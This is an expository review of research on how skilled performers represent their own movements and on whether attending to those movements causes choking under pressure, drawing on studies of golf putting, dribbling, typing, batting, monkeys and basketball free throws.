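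McLeod and Maass had earlier simulated the evolution of a small neural network whose input was the changing angle of gaze and whose output was an acceleration forwards or backwards. After about 50 generations, the network arrived at the same place and time as the ball, and its angle of gaze rose in the same way as a human fielder's. The strategy was in the strengths of its connections, and the network contained no explicit statement of it. Reed and colleagues think people's knowledge of catching takes a similar form.

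They also suggest that this ignorance is useful. Many people believe that their gaze follows the ball up and down, but a fielder who ran in a way that made this true would never catch the ball. If beliefs could control how she runs, this one would make her worse at catching. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiments did not test it, because nobody tried to catch a ball by following the mistaken belief.

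### Errors that people make without reporting them

People who cannot describe their movements may still notice errors in them. Logan and Matthew Crump tested noticing and reporting separately in *Cognitive Illusions of Authorship Reveal Hierarchical Error Detection in Skilled Typists* (2010). Typists copied words while their typing appeared on a screen. Sometimes the computer secretly inserted an error into a correctly typed word, and sometimes it corrected a typist's error. The typists tended to take the blame for the inserted errors and the credit for the corrected words. But their typing slowed after their own errors, even when the screen showed the word as correct, and did not slow after the inserted ones.

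Logan explains this with two control loops, described in *Typing expertise in a large student population*. An outer loop chooses the words, and an inner loop automatically turns each word into keystrokes. If the outer loop monitors the screen and the inner loop monitors the keystrokes, false feedback on the screen will mislead only the outer loop. Logan suggested in Science News' *The fingers don’t lie* that error correction may be organised the same way, with a lower system that carries out the task and a higher one that assigns credit and blame.

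The typists reasonably trusted the screen, which is normally excellent evidence of what someone has typed. The slowing does not by itself prove that anything detected the error, because a brief lapse might both cause a wrong keystroke and delay the ones after it. But the experiment does show that the timing of a typist's keystrokes depended on what she had actually typed, while her report depended largely on what she saw.

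To look for the moment of error detection, Maidhof, Rieger and colleagues (2009), in *Nobody Is Perfect*, recorded the electrical activity of expert pianists' brains while they played scales and patterns with both hands. About 100 milliseconds before a note sounded, brain activity differed between wrong notes and right ones. The pianists also pressed the wrong keys later and more slowly, as might happen if an attempt to stop the movement came too late.

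*Error monitoring in musicians*, a 2013 review, reports that the difference appeared 150 to 80 milliseconds before the note when pianists played about three notes a second, and 70 to 20 milliseconds before it when they played eight. Detection might start earlier when there is more time between notes, but the review notes that the shift could be an artefact of the method.

The earlier comparisons were also flawed because the right and wrong notes came at different tempi. Maidhof, Pitkäniemi and Tervaniemi (2013), in *Predictive error detection in pianists*, therefore compared notes played at similar tempi and also tracked finger movements. The signal still appeared before wrong notes, but it also appeared before correct notes that came just ahead of a wrong one, which makes it look less like a judgment of a particular keystroke.

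*Not all errors are alike*, a 2021 study of musicians playing together, casts doubt on whether the signal reflects error detection. The signal came about 80 milliseconds before the error, which should have left time to respond. Yet the players left wrong notes uncorrected, while they corrected extra notes within 30 milliseconds of playing them. The study suggests that the signal marks a performance already breaking down. This objection has some force, but a system could detect an error too late to stop a finger, or detect that something was wrong without identifying what to do instead. On present evidence, brain activity changes before the wrong note sounds, but it is unsettled whether that change is error detection.

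### Predicting one's own movements

The usual reason for expecting early detection is that skilled movement is too fast to rely on feedback alone. A pianist who plays eight notes a second has 125 milliseconds for each. Signals take time to travel from her finger to her brain and back, so she is already on the next note before she can feel and react to the last one. Many scientists who study movement therefore think that the nervous system relies on forward models. On this view, a forward model receives a copy of each command to the muscles and predicts the resulting sensation before it arrives. When the prediction matches the sensation, the nervous system damps the sensation down.

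This would explain why people find it hard to tickle themselves. Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert (1999), in *Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli*, had people move a robot arm with the left hand while a second robot stroked the right palm with a piece of foam. People found this less ticklish than when the second robot moved on its own. The experimenters then delayed the second robot's movement or rotated its path relative to the hand's. The touch became more ticklish as the delay grew to 200 milliseconds and as the rotation grew to 90 degrees.

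People produced the touch themselves in all these conditions, so knowing that they were doing it cannot explain the change. A general dulling of touch during movement cannot explain it either, because that should not depend on the angle of the foam's path. Something in the nervous system must have represented when the touch should come and in what direction.

People also correct their movements without knowing it. Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited conscious monitoring of motor performance in normal subjects*, asked people to draw a straight line to a target with their hand out of sight. A screen showed them only the line, which a computer had tilted by up to 10 degrees. Participants steered their hands to the side to make the line on the screen straight, but they reported moving their hands roughly straight ahead. As with the typists, their reports matched what they saw on the screen.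 But these participants had made accurate corrections without noticing, which a passing lapse could not explain.

The patient Ian Waterman shows how much ordinary movement depends on information that people never mention. In 1971, when he was 19, an illness destroyed his sense of touch and limb position from the neck down. He could still feel pain and temperature, and his muscles and motor nerves still worked, but at first he could not control his body. In *Pride and a Daily Marathon* (1991), the neurophysiologist Jonathan Cole describes how Waterman taught himself to move again by looking at his limbs and thinking about what they had to do. He learned to sit, then to stand, and eventually to walk and hold down a job. Moving took constant concentration, and he fell over if the lights went out.

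Waterman lost sensation, but his brain may still have been able to predict the results of its commands. He could check those predictions only by sight. His case is therefore better evidence that movement depends on unreported bodily feedback than that it depends on forward models in particular. It also complicates the idea that attention to a movement is harmful, because he could hardly move without it.

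The self-model that guides a person's actions can therefore differ from the one she can report. Typists and fielders can report only a patchy or mistaken model of what they do, but they perform well because their nervous systems keep track of their movements anyway. Waterman lost much of the sensory feedback that this unreported tracking needs, and had to replace it with knowledge he could attend to and describe. So when a skilled person cannot explain a movement, her nervous system may still represent it. But these unreported models cover only narrow things, such as where a hand is or how a touch should feel a fraction of a second from now. A fielder's unreported knowledge can get her to the ball without including how good a fielder she is or what the score is.

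## Experiments that direct attention to the movement

Typists and fielders may know little about their own movements, but this does not show that attending to those movements would make them perform worse. Psychologists have tested whether it does by telling skilled people to attend to part of a movement and measuring their performance.

In the usual design, the same person performs under two conditions. In the dual-task condition, she also does an unrelated task, such as listening for a particular tone. In the skill-focused condition, she also reports something about her own movement. Both conditions give her something extra to do, so a difference in her performance should come from where she directed her attention rather than from the extra work. Experimenters then compare experts with novices, because explicit monitoring theory predicts opposite results for the two groups.

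*When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (Beilock, Carr and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1979 study by Leavitt in which ice hockey players steered a puck around pylons while identifying shapes on a screen. The second task made novices much worse but did not affect experienced players. However, novices spend a lot of time looking down at the puck, so they may have done worse because they could not look in two places at once. Beilock and Carr therefore used sounds for the second task.

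### Putting and dribbling

Beilock and colleagues first tested 21 students who had played at least two years of high-school varsity golf or had a handicap below 8. The golfers putted from 1.2 to 1.5 metres towards a square of tape on an indoor carpet. After 20 practice putts, they took 20 while listening to a series of tones and saying "tone" whenever they heard the target tone. They took another 20 while monitoring their swing and saying "stop" at the exact moment the club stopped moving. The order of these two sets varied between golfers.

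On average, the ball stopped 15.1 cm from the target during practice, 13.7 cm with the tones, and 19.4 cm when the golfers monitored the swing. Psychologists often express such differences as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The golfers did worse when monitoring the swing than when listening to the tones (*d* = 1.26) or practicing (*d* = 0.94). The slight improvement from practice to tones could have been due to chance.

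The golfers always practiced first, which makes the evidence that monitoring hurt their putting more convincing, because they had longer to get used to the carpet before they monitored their swings. They missed only about one target tone in 40, and those who missed more tended to putt worse (r = 0.47), so ignoring the tones does not explain their good putting.

A follow-up added novices and changed the instruction. The 18 experts and 18 novices tried to keep the club head straight and said "straight" as it met the ball. The experts again putted worse than they did with tones, and the novices putted better. The experts' average change was about 1.8 times the standard deviation of the change across golfers, and the novices' was about 0.75 times. (These ratios are on a different scale from *d*.) But the novices did no better when they attended to the club than they had in practice, so the result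 is clearer evidence that the distracting tones hurt them than that attending to the club helped.

Experts and novices differ in more than practice, since the experts may also have had more talent or cared more about the result. The second experiment by Beilock and colleagues partly avoids this problem because it compares the same people's stronger and weaker feet. Ten novices and ten experienced soccer players, who averaged 13 years of competitive play, dribbled a ball around six cones. All 20 were right-footed. In the dual-task condition, they listened to a list of words and repeated the word "thorn" when they heard it. In the skill-focused condition, they heard a tone at an unpredictable moment and had to say whether they had just touched the ball with the inside or the outside of the foot.

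| Average time in seconds | Practice | Attending to the foot | Listening for a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, right foot | 6.85 | 8.38 | 6.55 |
| Experienced, left foot | 7.93 | 7.01 | 8.21 |
| Novice, right foot | 10.26 | 8.81 | 9.70 |
| Novice, left foot | 11.02 | 9.30 | 10.47 |

The experienced players were almost two seconds slower with the right foot when they attended to it than when they listened for the word (*d* = 1.62), but more than a second faster with the left (*d* = 1.25). When they attended to the foot they were using, they dribbled faster with the left, their weaker foot, than with the right. The novices were somewhat faster with either foot when they attended to it (*d* = 0.56 for the right and 0.59 for the left).

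During practice, the experienced players were more than two seconds faster with their left feet than the novices were with their right. So attention can still help someone who is already fairly good, and the harm may begin only at a high level of skill. But with ten people in each group and two runs per foot in each condition, the experiment is too small to establish where that level is. The experimenters also repeated any run in which a player made a dribbling error, so the times would not show whether attention made people lose the ball more often.

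### Batting and typing

Unlike golfers or dribblers, batters can't slow down to answer a question about their movement. In 2004, Rob Gray had baseball players bat in a simulator. When a tone sounded, they had to judge either its pitch or whether the bat was moving up or down at that instant. Experienced players batted worse when they judged the bat's movement, but not when they judged the tone. Less skilled players showed the opposite pattern.

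In a similar experiment in 2009, Logan and Crump showed skilled typists words and told them to type either every letter or only the letters that belong to one hand. The typists were slower and less accurate when typing for one hand. They did not have the same trouble when colours marked the letters to type, so the difficulty was not simply in typing part of a word. Their typing also suffered when every letter in the word belonged to the hand they were told to use.

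Logan and Crump explained this with the two control loops that Logan uses to explain typing errors. The outer loop, which chooses the words, has no information about which hand will type which letter. To keep the wrong hand still, it has to monitor the inner loop and slow it down to leave time to intervene. In Beilock and Carr's explanation, by contrast, attention splits a practised movement into its old parts. If Logan and Crump are right, the typist's skill stays intact and she loses time because she is checking her typing.

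### Hurried putts

If experts perform worse when they attend to their movements, they might perform better with less time to do so. The follow-up to the golf experiment tested this with another 20 novices and 20 experienced golfers. Each took 120 putts with as much time as they wanted and 120 as fast as they could, with a limit of three seconds per putt. They aimed at circles of light on the carpet, 116 or 158 cm away.

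The novices putted less accurately when they hurried, as people usually do. The experts putted more accurately when they hurried, taking 1.3 seconds per putt instead of 2.9. The average change in accuracy was about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the individual golfers' changes for the experts, and about 0.9 times for the novices.

It is less clear why the experts improved. The stopwatch ran from the golfer's stance until the putter met the ball, so it timed her preparation as well as her stroke. The experimenters did not measure what she was thinking about. She may have had less time to monitor her stroke, or less time to reconsider where to aim. The experts also had little to lose by hurrying, because they putted on a flat carpet, 20 times in a row from the same distance. On a real green, a golfer who hurries may misread the slope.

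Afterwards, the golfers rated how each instruction had affected them, from 1 (negatively) to 7 (positively), with 4 meaning no effect. The novices noticed that hurrying hurt them, rating it 3.1 against 4.0 for taking their time. The experts rated hurrying 3.95 and taking their time 3.70, a difference that could easily have been chance. One expert wrote, "The faster I did, the better I did", but as a group the experts had putted better in a hurry without clearly noticing it. They therefore had a gap in what they knew about their own abilities, as well as in what they could say about their movements, though the task was unusual and new to them.

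### Attending to the body or to the effect

A much larger body of research compares instructions to focus on the body, such as the arms during a golf swing, with instructions to focus on the effect of the movement, such as the motion of the club or the path of the ball. These are called internal and external focus. Wulf, whose constrained action hypothesis favours an external focus, began this work in 1998 with people learning to use a ski simulator and a balance platform.

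By this definition, the golfers who monitored the club head and putted badly had an external focus. The two lines of research seem to disagree about whether attending to the club helps, but they could both be right. Beilock and Carr compared attending to the club with listening to tones, while Wulf compares it with attending to the arms. It could be better than attending to the arms and still worse than listening to tones.

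Wulf (2016), in *An external focus of attention is a condition sine qua non*, argues that an external focus has consistently improved performance or learning over a wide range of tasks, and that there is no convincing evidence that performers' preferences or their familiarity with a focus make any difference. Toner and Moran (2016), in *On the importance of critical thinking*, argue that elite athletes have to alternate between an internal and an external focus if they are to keep improving.

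Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, at first supported Wulf. The largest is *Superiority of External Attentional Focus for Motor Performance and Learning* (Chua, Jimenez-Diaz and colleagues, 2021), which Wulf co-authored. It measured the advantage of an external focus by Hedges' g, which is *d* corrected for small samples. The advantage was 0.26 for immediate performance (73 studies, 1,824 participants). It was 0.58 both for retaining a skill and for transferring it to a new version of the task (40 studies, 1,274 participants). The advantage did not depend on age, health or skill level.

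These averages are reliable only if the published studies are representative of all the studies conducted. Suppose that focus makes no difference. An experiment with ten people in each of two groups will reach the usual threshold of statistical significance only if chance produces a difference of at least about 0.94 standard deviations. With 100 people in each group, 0.28 is enough. If researchers publish mainly the significant results in favour of an external focus, the small published studies will show large benefits, the big ones will show small benefits, and the average will be well above zero.

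McKay, Corson and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Bias, Not External Focus*, therefore reanalysed the data from the 2021 meta-analysis. They fitted 36 statistical models with different assumptions about whether focus has an effect, whether the effect varies between studies, and which results go unpublished. Some models assumed that a study's chance of publication depended on its p-value. The researchers used others to check whether less precise studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of reporting bias. They then averaged the models' estimates, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better.

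| Outcome | Chua and colleagues' estimate (g) | McKay and colleagues' corrected estimate (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate performance | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| Retention | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Transfer | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Efficiency of muscle activity | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Focusing further from the body | 0.22 | −0.01 |

Chua and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They analyzed only the non-significant results, which a preference for significant ones could not have inflated, and still found an advantage for the external focus. They concluded that no amount of publication bias could explain it. But this check works only if all non-significant results are equally likely to be published. If researchers are more willing to publish results that narrowly miss significance or point in the expected direction, then the published non-significant results are inflated too. In some of the best-fitting models in the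 reanalysis, publication depended on the direction of the result.

The reanalysis gives stronger evidence against an effect on immediate performance than on retention. For immediate performance, the data were almost six times as likely if the average effect is zero as if it is not. For retention, they were only 1.3 times as likely, and the plausible range for the effect ran from −0.17 to 0.74. McKay and colleagues acknowledge that they may have corrected too much, and they conclude that nobody yet knows whether an external focus helps.

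They also found that the effect varied widely between studies and could not explain why. For immediate performance, the standard deviation of the true effects was about 0.40. With an average near zero, most effects would lie between about −0.8 and 0.8, and an internal focus would be better almost as often as an external one. Some of this variation may come from flaws in the studies. But if much of it is real, a single rule about where to direct attention would be wrong about half the time, even if it were right on average.

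Newer work has not settled the question. Favre-Bulle, Nyfeler and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of different attentional foci*, pooled 12 randomised trials with 566 adults training for a sport. Straight after training, people with an external focus did much better than control groups, by about one standard deviation. However, the trials' results were inconsistent, and the researchers advise caution about this finding. On later tests, a holistic focus (attention to the overall feel of the movement) worked best, but only one trial had used it.

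*A proximal external focus does not benefit skilled skiers* (2024) reports that skilled junior slalom racers, aged 14 on average, were no faster with an external focus than with an internal or a control focus. *Comparison of internal vs. external vs. holistic attentional focus in golf putting* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which 24 boys aged 10 to 12 putted with internal, external and holistic instructions. All three brought the ball closer to the hole than no instruction did, with no reliable difference between them. But the boys always putted without instructions first, so they may have improved because of practice, especially as half of them had never played golf.

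### Golfers left to themselves

Skilled golfers gave the opposite result when tested without instructions. For *Superior Performance in Skilled Golfers Characterized by Dynamic Neuromotor Processes* (2021), Wang, Frank and colleagues recruited 12 golfers with an average handicap of about 3 and almost ten years' experience. They set each golfer's putting distance, about three metres on average, so that she holed roughly half her putts. Each golfer took 40 putts as she normally would, 40 while focusing on the position of the clubface, and 40 while focusing on the movement and feel of her hands.

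The golfers holed the most putts when they had no instruction. Counting holed putts as zero, their average distance from the hole was 11.2 cm without instruction, 16.3 cm when they focused on the clubface and 14.6 cm when they focused on their hands. Results under the two instructions did not differ reliably, contrary to what Wulf's hypothesis predicts.

The study was small, and its fixed order of conditions is a serious weakness. Every golfer putted first without instructions, then with the clubface instruction, then with the hand instruction. The researchers found no change in accuracy between the first 15 and last 15 putts in each condition, which is evidence against steady tiring or learning. But this doesn't rule out that the golfers lost interest between conditions, or that following one instruction affected their later putting. The corrected p-values, 0.049 and 0.036, were also close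 to the usual threshold of 0.05.

If the result holds up, it changes how to read the earlier experiments. After each putt, the golfers rated what they had focused on. Without instructions, they focused mainly on the path of the ball, so each instruction replaced a focus they would have chosen themselves. An experiment that compares only an external with an internal focus cannot detect the effect of this replacement, because both groups have given up their own choice, and one instruction may look good only because the other is worse.

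The same problem affects the comparison between tones and skill-focused attention. In the 2002 putting experiment, a tone came about every two seconds and the golfers rarely missed a target tone. They probably had plenty of attention left for the putt and could use it as they liked. In the skill-focused condition, they had to use their attention during the stroke to watch for the exact moment when the club stopped, and it is hard to see why a golfer would ever choose to do that. They may have putted worse because they were attending to the wrong thing, or because the task kept them from attending to the right one, rather than because they were attending to their movement at all.

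Brain recordings from the 2021 study fit the idea that golfers attend to different things at different moments. Wang and colleagues measured how closely electrical activity at the front of the scalp matched activity over the left temple, which they take as a sign of verbal, deliberate control. When golfers putted without instructions, the match was similar to the clubface condition two seconds before the putt and to the hand condition in the last second. They read this as a switch from automatic to more deliberate control, and as support for meshed control. The inference is weak, because the measure is an indirect sign of attention and 12 people is very few. It would still be odd if golfers putted best when, just before the stroke, they did what explicit monitoring theory says should hurt them.

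The results from putting and dribbling support the narrower claim that experts tend to perform worse when an experimenter briefly directs their attention to one part of a well-practised movement. The best evidence comes from closed tasks, in which the surroundings stay the same and the person repeats nearly the same movement. The experts followed the instruction for 20 putts or a few runs around the cones, so they had little chance to get used to it.

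Experts who choose to monitor themselves differ from participants who are told to do so. A golfer whose putts keep drifting left may decide to check her grip. She chooses what to watch and when, stops once she has found the fault, and may have practised such checks for years. To find out whether they make her putting worse, an experimenter would have to let her use them on some putts and prevent her from using them on others.

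## Performance under pressure, in the laboratory and in competition

The golfers who monitored their swings did so because an experimenter told them to. Competitors usually get no such instruction, so explicit monitoring theory also depends on the claims that pressure itself makes skilled people attend to their movements and that this attention makes them fail. Psychologists have good evidence that pressure often worsens performance, but much less evidence that attention to movement is the reason.

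Baumeister published his theory in 1984 with six experiments that tested attention and pressure separately. In three, people did worse at tasks of skill and coordination when they attended to how they were performing. In the other three, they did worse when he put them under pressure with a cash incentive, an audience or implicit competition. People who were not usually self-conscious choked more than people who were, perhaps because self-conscious people were already used to watching themselves. But in a later study of 66 athletes who shot basketball free throws for money, with an audience and a camera, the more self-conscious ones were more likely to choke.

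### Learning without rules

In 1992 Masters tested his proposal that people choke less if they learn a skill without forming rules about it. He recruited 40 people who were new to putting, split them into five groups of eight, and had them each take 400 putts over four days. One group read coaching instructions before every session. Two groups called out a random letter each time a metronome clicked, every 1.5 seconds at first and every second later. Masters hoped this would keep them too busy to work out any rules. The other two groups simply practised.

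On the fifth day, everyone took another 100 putts without calling out letters. Masters put three of the groups under stress: the one given instructions, one of the letter groups, and one that had simply practised. He told them that their £12 fee could rise to £15 or fall to £1, depending on the verdict of a golf expert behind a one-way mirror. The expert had supposedly played in the British Open. He could leave by a hidden exit while a recording of his coughs suggested that he was still there.

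Heart rates and anxiety scores rose reliably in these three groups but not in the other two. Afterwards, the people who had called out letters could write down far fewer rules than the rest. Under stress, the letter group kept improving, while the other two stressed groups did not.

Failing to improve is a mild form of choking, and Masters claimed only partial support for his hypothesis. The stressed letter group had also just stopped doing a demanding second task, which might have improved their putting with or without stress. Masters controlled for this with another letter group, which dropped the task but faced no stress. But with only eight people in each group, the comparison can rule out very little.

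Attempts to repeat the experiment gave conflicting results. Hardy, Mullen and Jones (1996), in *Knowledge and conscious control of motor actions under stress*, tested 32 people in four groups. Both groups that had learned without rules kept improving under stress, but the group with instructions did not. A replication by Bright and Freedman (1998) instead favoured the explanation that the putting had become easier. Oldham (2001) suspected that the two teams had given people different amounts of practice. His first test of this failed because his stress manipulation didn't work, but a further experiment supported the idea.

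A newer experiment used sequences of movements instead of putts. The Psychonomic Society's *Choking under pressure: The incidental Heimlich* describes how Lee and colleagues trained two groups, one with cues that made people aware of the sequences and one without. Everyone then performed for cash, and large rewards hurt performance only in the group with cues. If over-arousal caused choking, both groups should have choked. But the cues also let people plan each sequence before they began to move, so the experiment doesn't show whether they choked because they were aware of the sequences or because they could plan them.

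### Practising in front of a camera

In the third experiment of their 2001 series, Beilock and Carr tested whether practice can get people used to being self-conscious. As Scientific American reported that year, 54 student novices learned to putt in one of three ways. Some practised normally. Others practised while listening for a target word in a list, as a distraction. The rest practised in front of a video camera, believing that a golf professional would criticise their putting. The experimenters then offered everyone money for putting well.

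According to the distraction account, practising with the word list should help because it resembles putting while worried, whereas according to explicit monitoring theory, practising on camera should help. When putting for money, people who had practised normally or with the word list did worse than they had just before, while those who had practised on camera did slightly better.

Beilock and Carr also tested alphabet arithmetic (problems such as A + 2 = C) and found no choking. They reasoned that a practised person remembers the answer, so there is no sequence of steps for attention to disrupt.

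The fourth experiment tested 32 novices under pressure twice, early in practice and much later. Half practised with the word list and half on camera. In the early test, both groups putted better under pressure. In the late test, the word-list group got worse by about 0.7 standard deviations of the individual changes, while the camera group improved by about 1.2. This fits the idea that pressure harms a skill only once it has become automatic.

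Practice on camera may have taught people to cope with other people's judgment, rather than with watching their own movements, so that the final test frightened them less. A 1997 experiment by Lewis and Linder is similarly ambiguous. They too found that practice on camera protected people's putting, and also that people choked less if they counted backwards from 100 while putting under pressure. If people choked because they were already distracted, a second distraction should have made them putt worse. But counting may also have helped by replacing their worries with a less harmful distraction.

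Beilock later found choking in a different kind of arithmetic, where distraction explains it better. In modular arithmetic, people judge whether statements such as 62 ≡ 18 (mod 4) are true. They subtract 18 from 62 and check whether the result, 44, divides evenly by 4. It does, so the statement is true. This problem is one of the harder ones because the subtraction involves borrowing from the tens column. Across four experiments, pressure hurt people only on hard problems they had not practised much. It did not hurt them on hard problems they had already solved 50 times and could presumably answer from memory. So practice seems to protect people from pressure in arithmetic, though it made them more vulnerable in the putting experiments.

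The laboratory effects can be fragile. In one later project, researchers tried to make novices choke at modular arithmetic and putting by offering them money and pretending to record them. The novices ran the tests on themselves, and the expected choking did not appear in either task. Augenstein had 30 golfers with handicaps below 15 hit drives under low and high pressure and found no reliable change in distance or accuracy.

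### An audience or a prize

These experiments mix different sources of pressure. Masters's golfers, for example, stood to lose money while an expert watched them. In *Choking Under Pressure* (2011), DeCaro, Thomas and colleagues separated the two. They expected a prize to make people worry about the result, and an audience to make them attend to what the audience could see.

DeCaro and colleagues had participants learn by trial and error to sort pictures into two categories. Each picture was a yellow or blue square containing one or two symbols, which were red or green and either circles or squares. Some categories had a simple rule, such as red symbols in category A and green ones in category B. Others combined three features, each counted as +1 or −1, and a picture belonged in category A if the total was above zero. Few people worked out that rule, but many learned to sort correctly anyway,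 apparently by getting a feel for the pictures. The researchers treated this second kind of learning as a stand-in for a motor skill.

In the main experiment, 130 students learned categories of both kinds, first without pressure and then under one of three conditions. Some continued as before. Some heard that they and a partner would each earn $10 if they improved by 20%, and that the partner had already succeeded. The rest worked in front of an experimenter with a video camera, supposedly for a film that students and professors would watch. A later experiment tested 65 students who had practised a repeating sequence of 12 key presses without being told that it repeated.

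| Task | Effect of the prize | Effect of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Categories with a simple rule | Slower learning | No reliable change |
| Categories that combine three features | No reliable change | Slower learning |
| Practised key sequence | No change | Less benefit from practice |

The students rated the prize and the camera as about equally stressful, so the differences in the table are not only due to how much pressure they felt. On the key-pressing task, students without pressure were about 10% faster on the sequence than on random keys. This advantage was still 10% with the prize but fell to 5% with the camera. The overall comparison narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

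The students' answers also suggested that the camera made them rely more on rules they could have stated when learning the three-feature categories. Those who relied on such rules most took longest to learn (r = 0.83 for rules about two features). Part of this correlation comes from the method, because the researchers inferred each student's strategy from the same answers they used to measure learning. In another experiment with 37 students, a distracting letter task removed the effect of the camera, and a task that made students think about each decision largely removed the effect of the prize.

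This division explains many of the earlier results, but not all. A cash award made Beilock and Carr's golfers choke, although the division implies that a prize should not affect a skill like putting. The golfers may also have felt watched, since somebody had to measure where each ball stopped. Lee's results with movement sequences are harder to explain this way, because the cash was the intended source of pressure.

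### Whether attention causes the decline

Gray's 2004 study of baseball batters comes closest to showing the process that explicit monitoring theory describes. In one experiment, some batters judged the bat's movement or the pitch of a tone while batting under pressure. They hit worse than before, but they judged the bat's movement more accurately and the tone no better. So the batters could know more about their own movement than they usually did, and they knew most when they were batting badly. The experiment does not show whether noticing their movement made them bat badly.

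*Conscious motor processing and the pressure-performance relationship* (Sullivan, Uiga and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 29 studies, with 904 participants, that measured both performance and conscious motor processing under pressure. Conscious motor processing here means attending to one's movements or trying to control them deliberately. The studies varied too much to average their results, so the reviewers counted how many reported effects supported each link in the theory.

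| Link | Effects | All tasks | Sports experts | Sports novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure makes performance worse | 80 | 53% | 43% | 55% |
| Pressure increases conscious motor processing | 56 | 64% | 45% | 33% |
| People whose conscious motor processing changes more also change more in performance | 12 | 42% | 0% | 33% |

The reviewers concluded that pressure generally increases conscious motor processing, but that the evidence is insufficient to say that this increase causes the decline in performance. Even the first conclusion depends heavily on tasks outside sport, such as walking or balancing on a raised platform. In those tasks, 79% of effects supported it, compared with 48% in sport. People near a drop have good reason to think about their feet, so it is a stretch to infer from them how a golfer behaves under pressure.

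Counting effects can also mislead, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The studies had 30 participants on average. If pressure lowered performance by half a standard deviation, an experiment with 15 people in each of two groups would detect it only about a quarter of the time. A score of 53% is therefore compatible with pressure nearly always doing some harm. The 0% for experts comes from very few effects, so we can conclude almost nothing from it.

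To show that pressure works through attention, researchers need a test of mediation. The standard version fits two equations:

M = i₁ + aP + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′P + bM + e₂

P is 1 under pressure and 0 otherwise, M is a measure of how much people monitor their movements, and Y is the size of their errors. The i terms are constants and the e terms are chance variation. Pressure raises monitoring by a, and each extra unit of monitoring adds b to the error when the pressure stays the same. Pressure therefore adds a × b to the error through monitoring, and c′ in other ways. For example, if pressure raises golfers' monitoring by 2 points on a scale, and each point adds 3 cm to their error, then monitoring adds 6 cm. If their putts finish 10 cm further from the hole under pressure, the remaining 4 cm is c′.

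Only two of the 29 studies tested what mediated the effect of pressure on performance, and neither found that it was monitoring. Cooke and colleagues (2011) found that heart rate and effort mediated the effect in golf putting, and Englert and Oudejans (2014) found that distraction mediated it in tennis serves. The reviewers excluded some studies that did confirm mediation by monitoring, because in those studies the way people had learned the skill affected how much they monitored it.

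Small samples are a particular problem here because a study has to detect both links, a and b. If each link were a correlation of 0.3, a study of 30 people would detect each one about 36% of the time and both only about 13% of the time. Two negative results are therefore only weak evidence against the theory.

Even a large positive result would not show that monitoring causes errors. A golfer may start to watch her wrists because she has missed two putts. Fear might also make her hands shake and turn her attention inwards, so that monitoring and errors rise together without one causing the other. A convincing study would measure monitoring before the errors occur, measure worry at the same time, and confirm that the participants felt the pressure. It would then reduce monitoring in some of them without reducing their worry, and test whether their performance recovered. Counting backwards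 is unsuitable for this because it may reduce worry as well as monitoring.

Movement recordings may avoid these problems, but they don't establish whether a performer was monitoring her own movements. Skilled golfers control the length of a putt largely by how far they swing the club down. Gray, Allsop and Williams (2013), in *Changes in putting kinematics associated with choking and excelling under pressure*, found that this relation was weaker in golfers who choked than in golfers who did well. The change in the relation correlated with the change in accuracy (r = −0.58) and resembled the change seen when golfers are told to attend to their stroke. But a golfer whose swing no longer matches the distance will miss whatever the cause, and anxiety might alter the swing in the same way in golfers who were not thinking about their stroke at all.

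### Monkeys and jackpots

Large rewards can hurt performance even in tasks that seem to leave little room for self-consciousness. Yu describes a study by Mobbs and colleagues in which people chased prey around a maze in a game like Pac-Man. They caught fewer of the prey worth £5 than of those worth 50p, and activity in the midbrain, which is rich in cells that release dopamine, rose with their errors. Yu reads this as support for the over-arousal account. Another group found that people with a stronger dislike of losses were more likely to choke, but Lee and Grafton found no such relation in a different game. In people who choked, Lee and Grafton found weaker links between frontal control areas and the motor cortex, which fits the distraction account better. Yu warns that such studies partly infer a mental state from the brain area that is active, and an area can be active for many reasons.

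In *Monkeys exhibit a paradoxical decrease in performance in high-stakes scenarios* (2021), Smoulder and colleagues trained three rhesus monkeys to make difficult reaches. Before each reach, a visual cue showed the monkeys how large the reward for success would be. They did better as the reward grew from small to large, but failed more often when a rare and unusually large "jackpot" was at stake. They failed because they reached too cautiously, which the researchers saw as a sign of monitoring.

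In *A neural basis of choking under pressure* (2024), the same group then recorded from the motor cortex while monkeys prepared to reach. As the reward grew, the activity moved towards a zone in which the monkeys performed best, but the jackpot moved it past that zone. The researchers concluded that reward signals interact with the signals that prepare movement in the motor cortex, in a way that could explain choking.

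Masters's theory cannot explain these failures, because monkeys have no verbal rules about reaching. Beilock and Carr's might, because a monkey could perhaps attend to its arm without words. Cautious reaching is weak evidence that it does, because an animal may slow down without monitoring its movements when a mistake would lose it a large reward. The recordings suggest a simpler process, in which the size of the reward directly disturbs the preparation of the movement.

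The monkeys choked even though their knowledge was entirely unstated. This suggests that unstated knowledge alone does not explain why, in Lee's experiment on movement sequences, people who had learned the sequences without cues did not choke. The monkeys and the people who did choke all knew which movement was coming and had time to prepare it. This comparison crosses species and tasks, so it is only suggestive, but it points to large rewards doing harm through preparation rather than description.

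Monkeys choke even though they can't describe their skills, so choking in people is not by itself evidence that they were describing or analysing what they did. Golfers may choke for a different reason than monkeys do.

### Free throws, putts, darts and penalties

Competition has higher stakes than laboratory experiments and provides far more data. If a player makes 75% of her shots normally and 72% under pressure, a researcher needs about 3,400 shots in each condition to detect the difference reliably.

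Basketball free throws are useful for studying performance under pressure because the distance never changes and nobody defends. In *Missed Shots at the Free-Throw Line* (2017), Toma analysed more than 2 million attempts from American college and professional games between 2002 and 2013. In the last 30 seconds of close games, success rates fell by 5.8 percentage points among professional women, 3.1 among professional men, 2.3 among college women and 2.1 among college men. The fall among professional men could have been chance, and men and women did not differ reliably. Among college men, the rate fell by 6 points more for those who later reached the NBA than for the rest.

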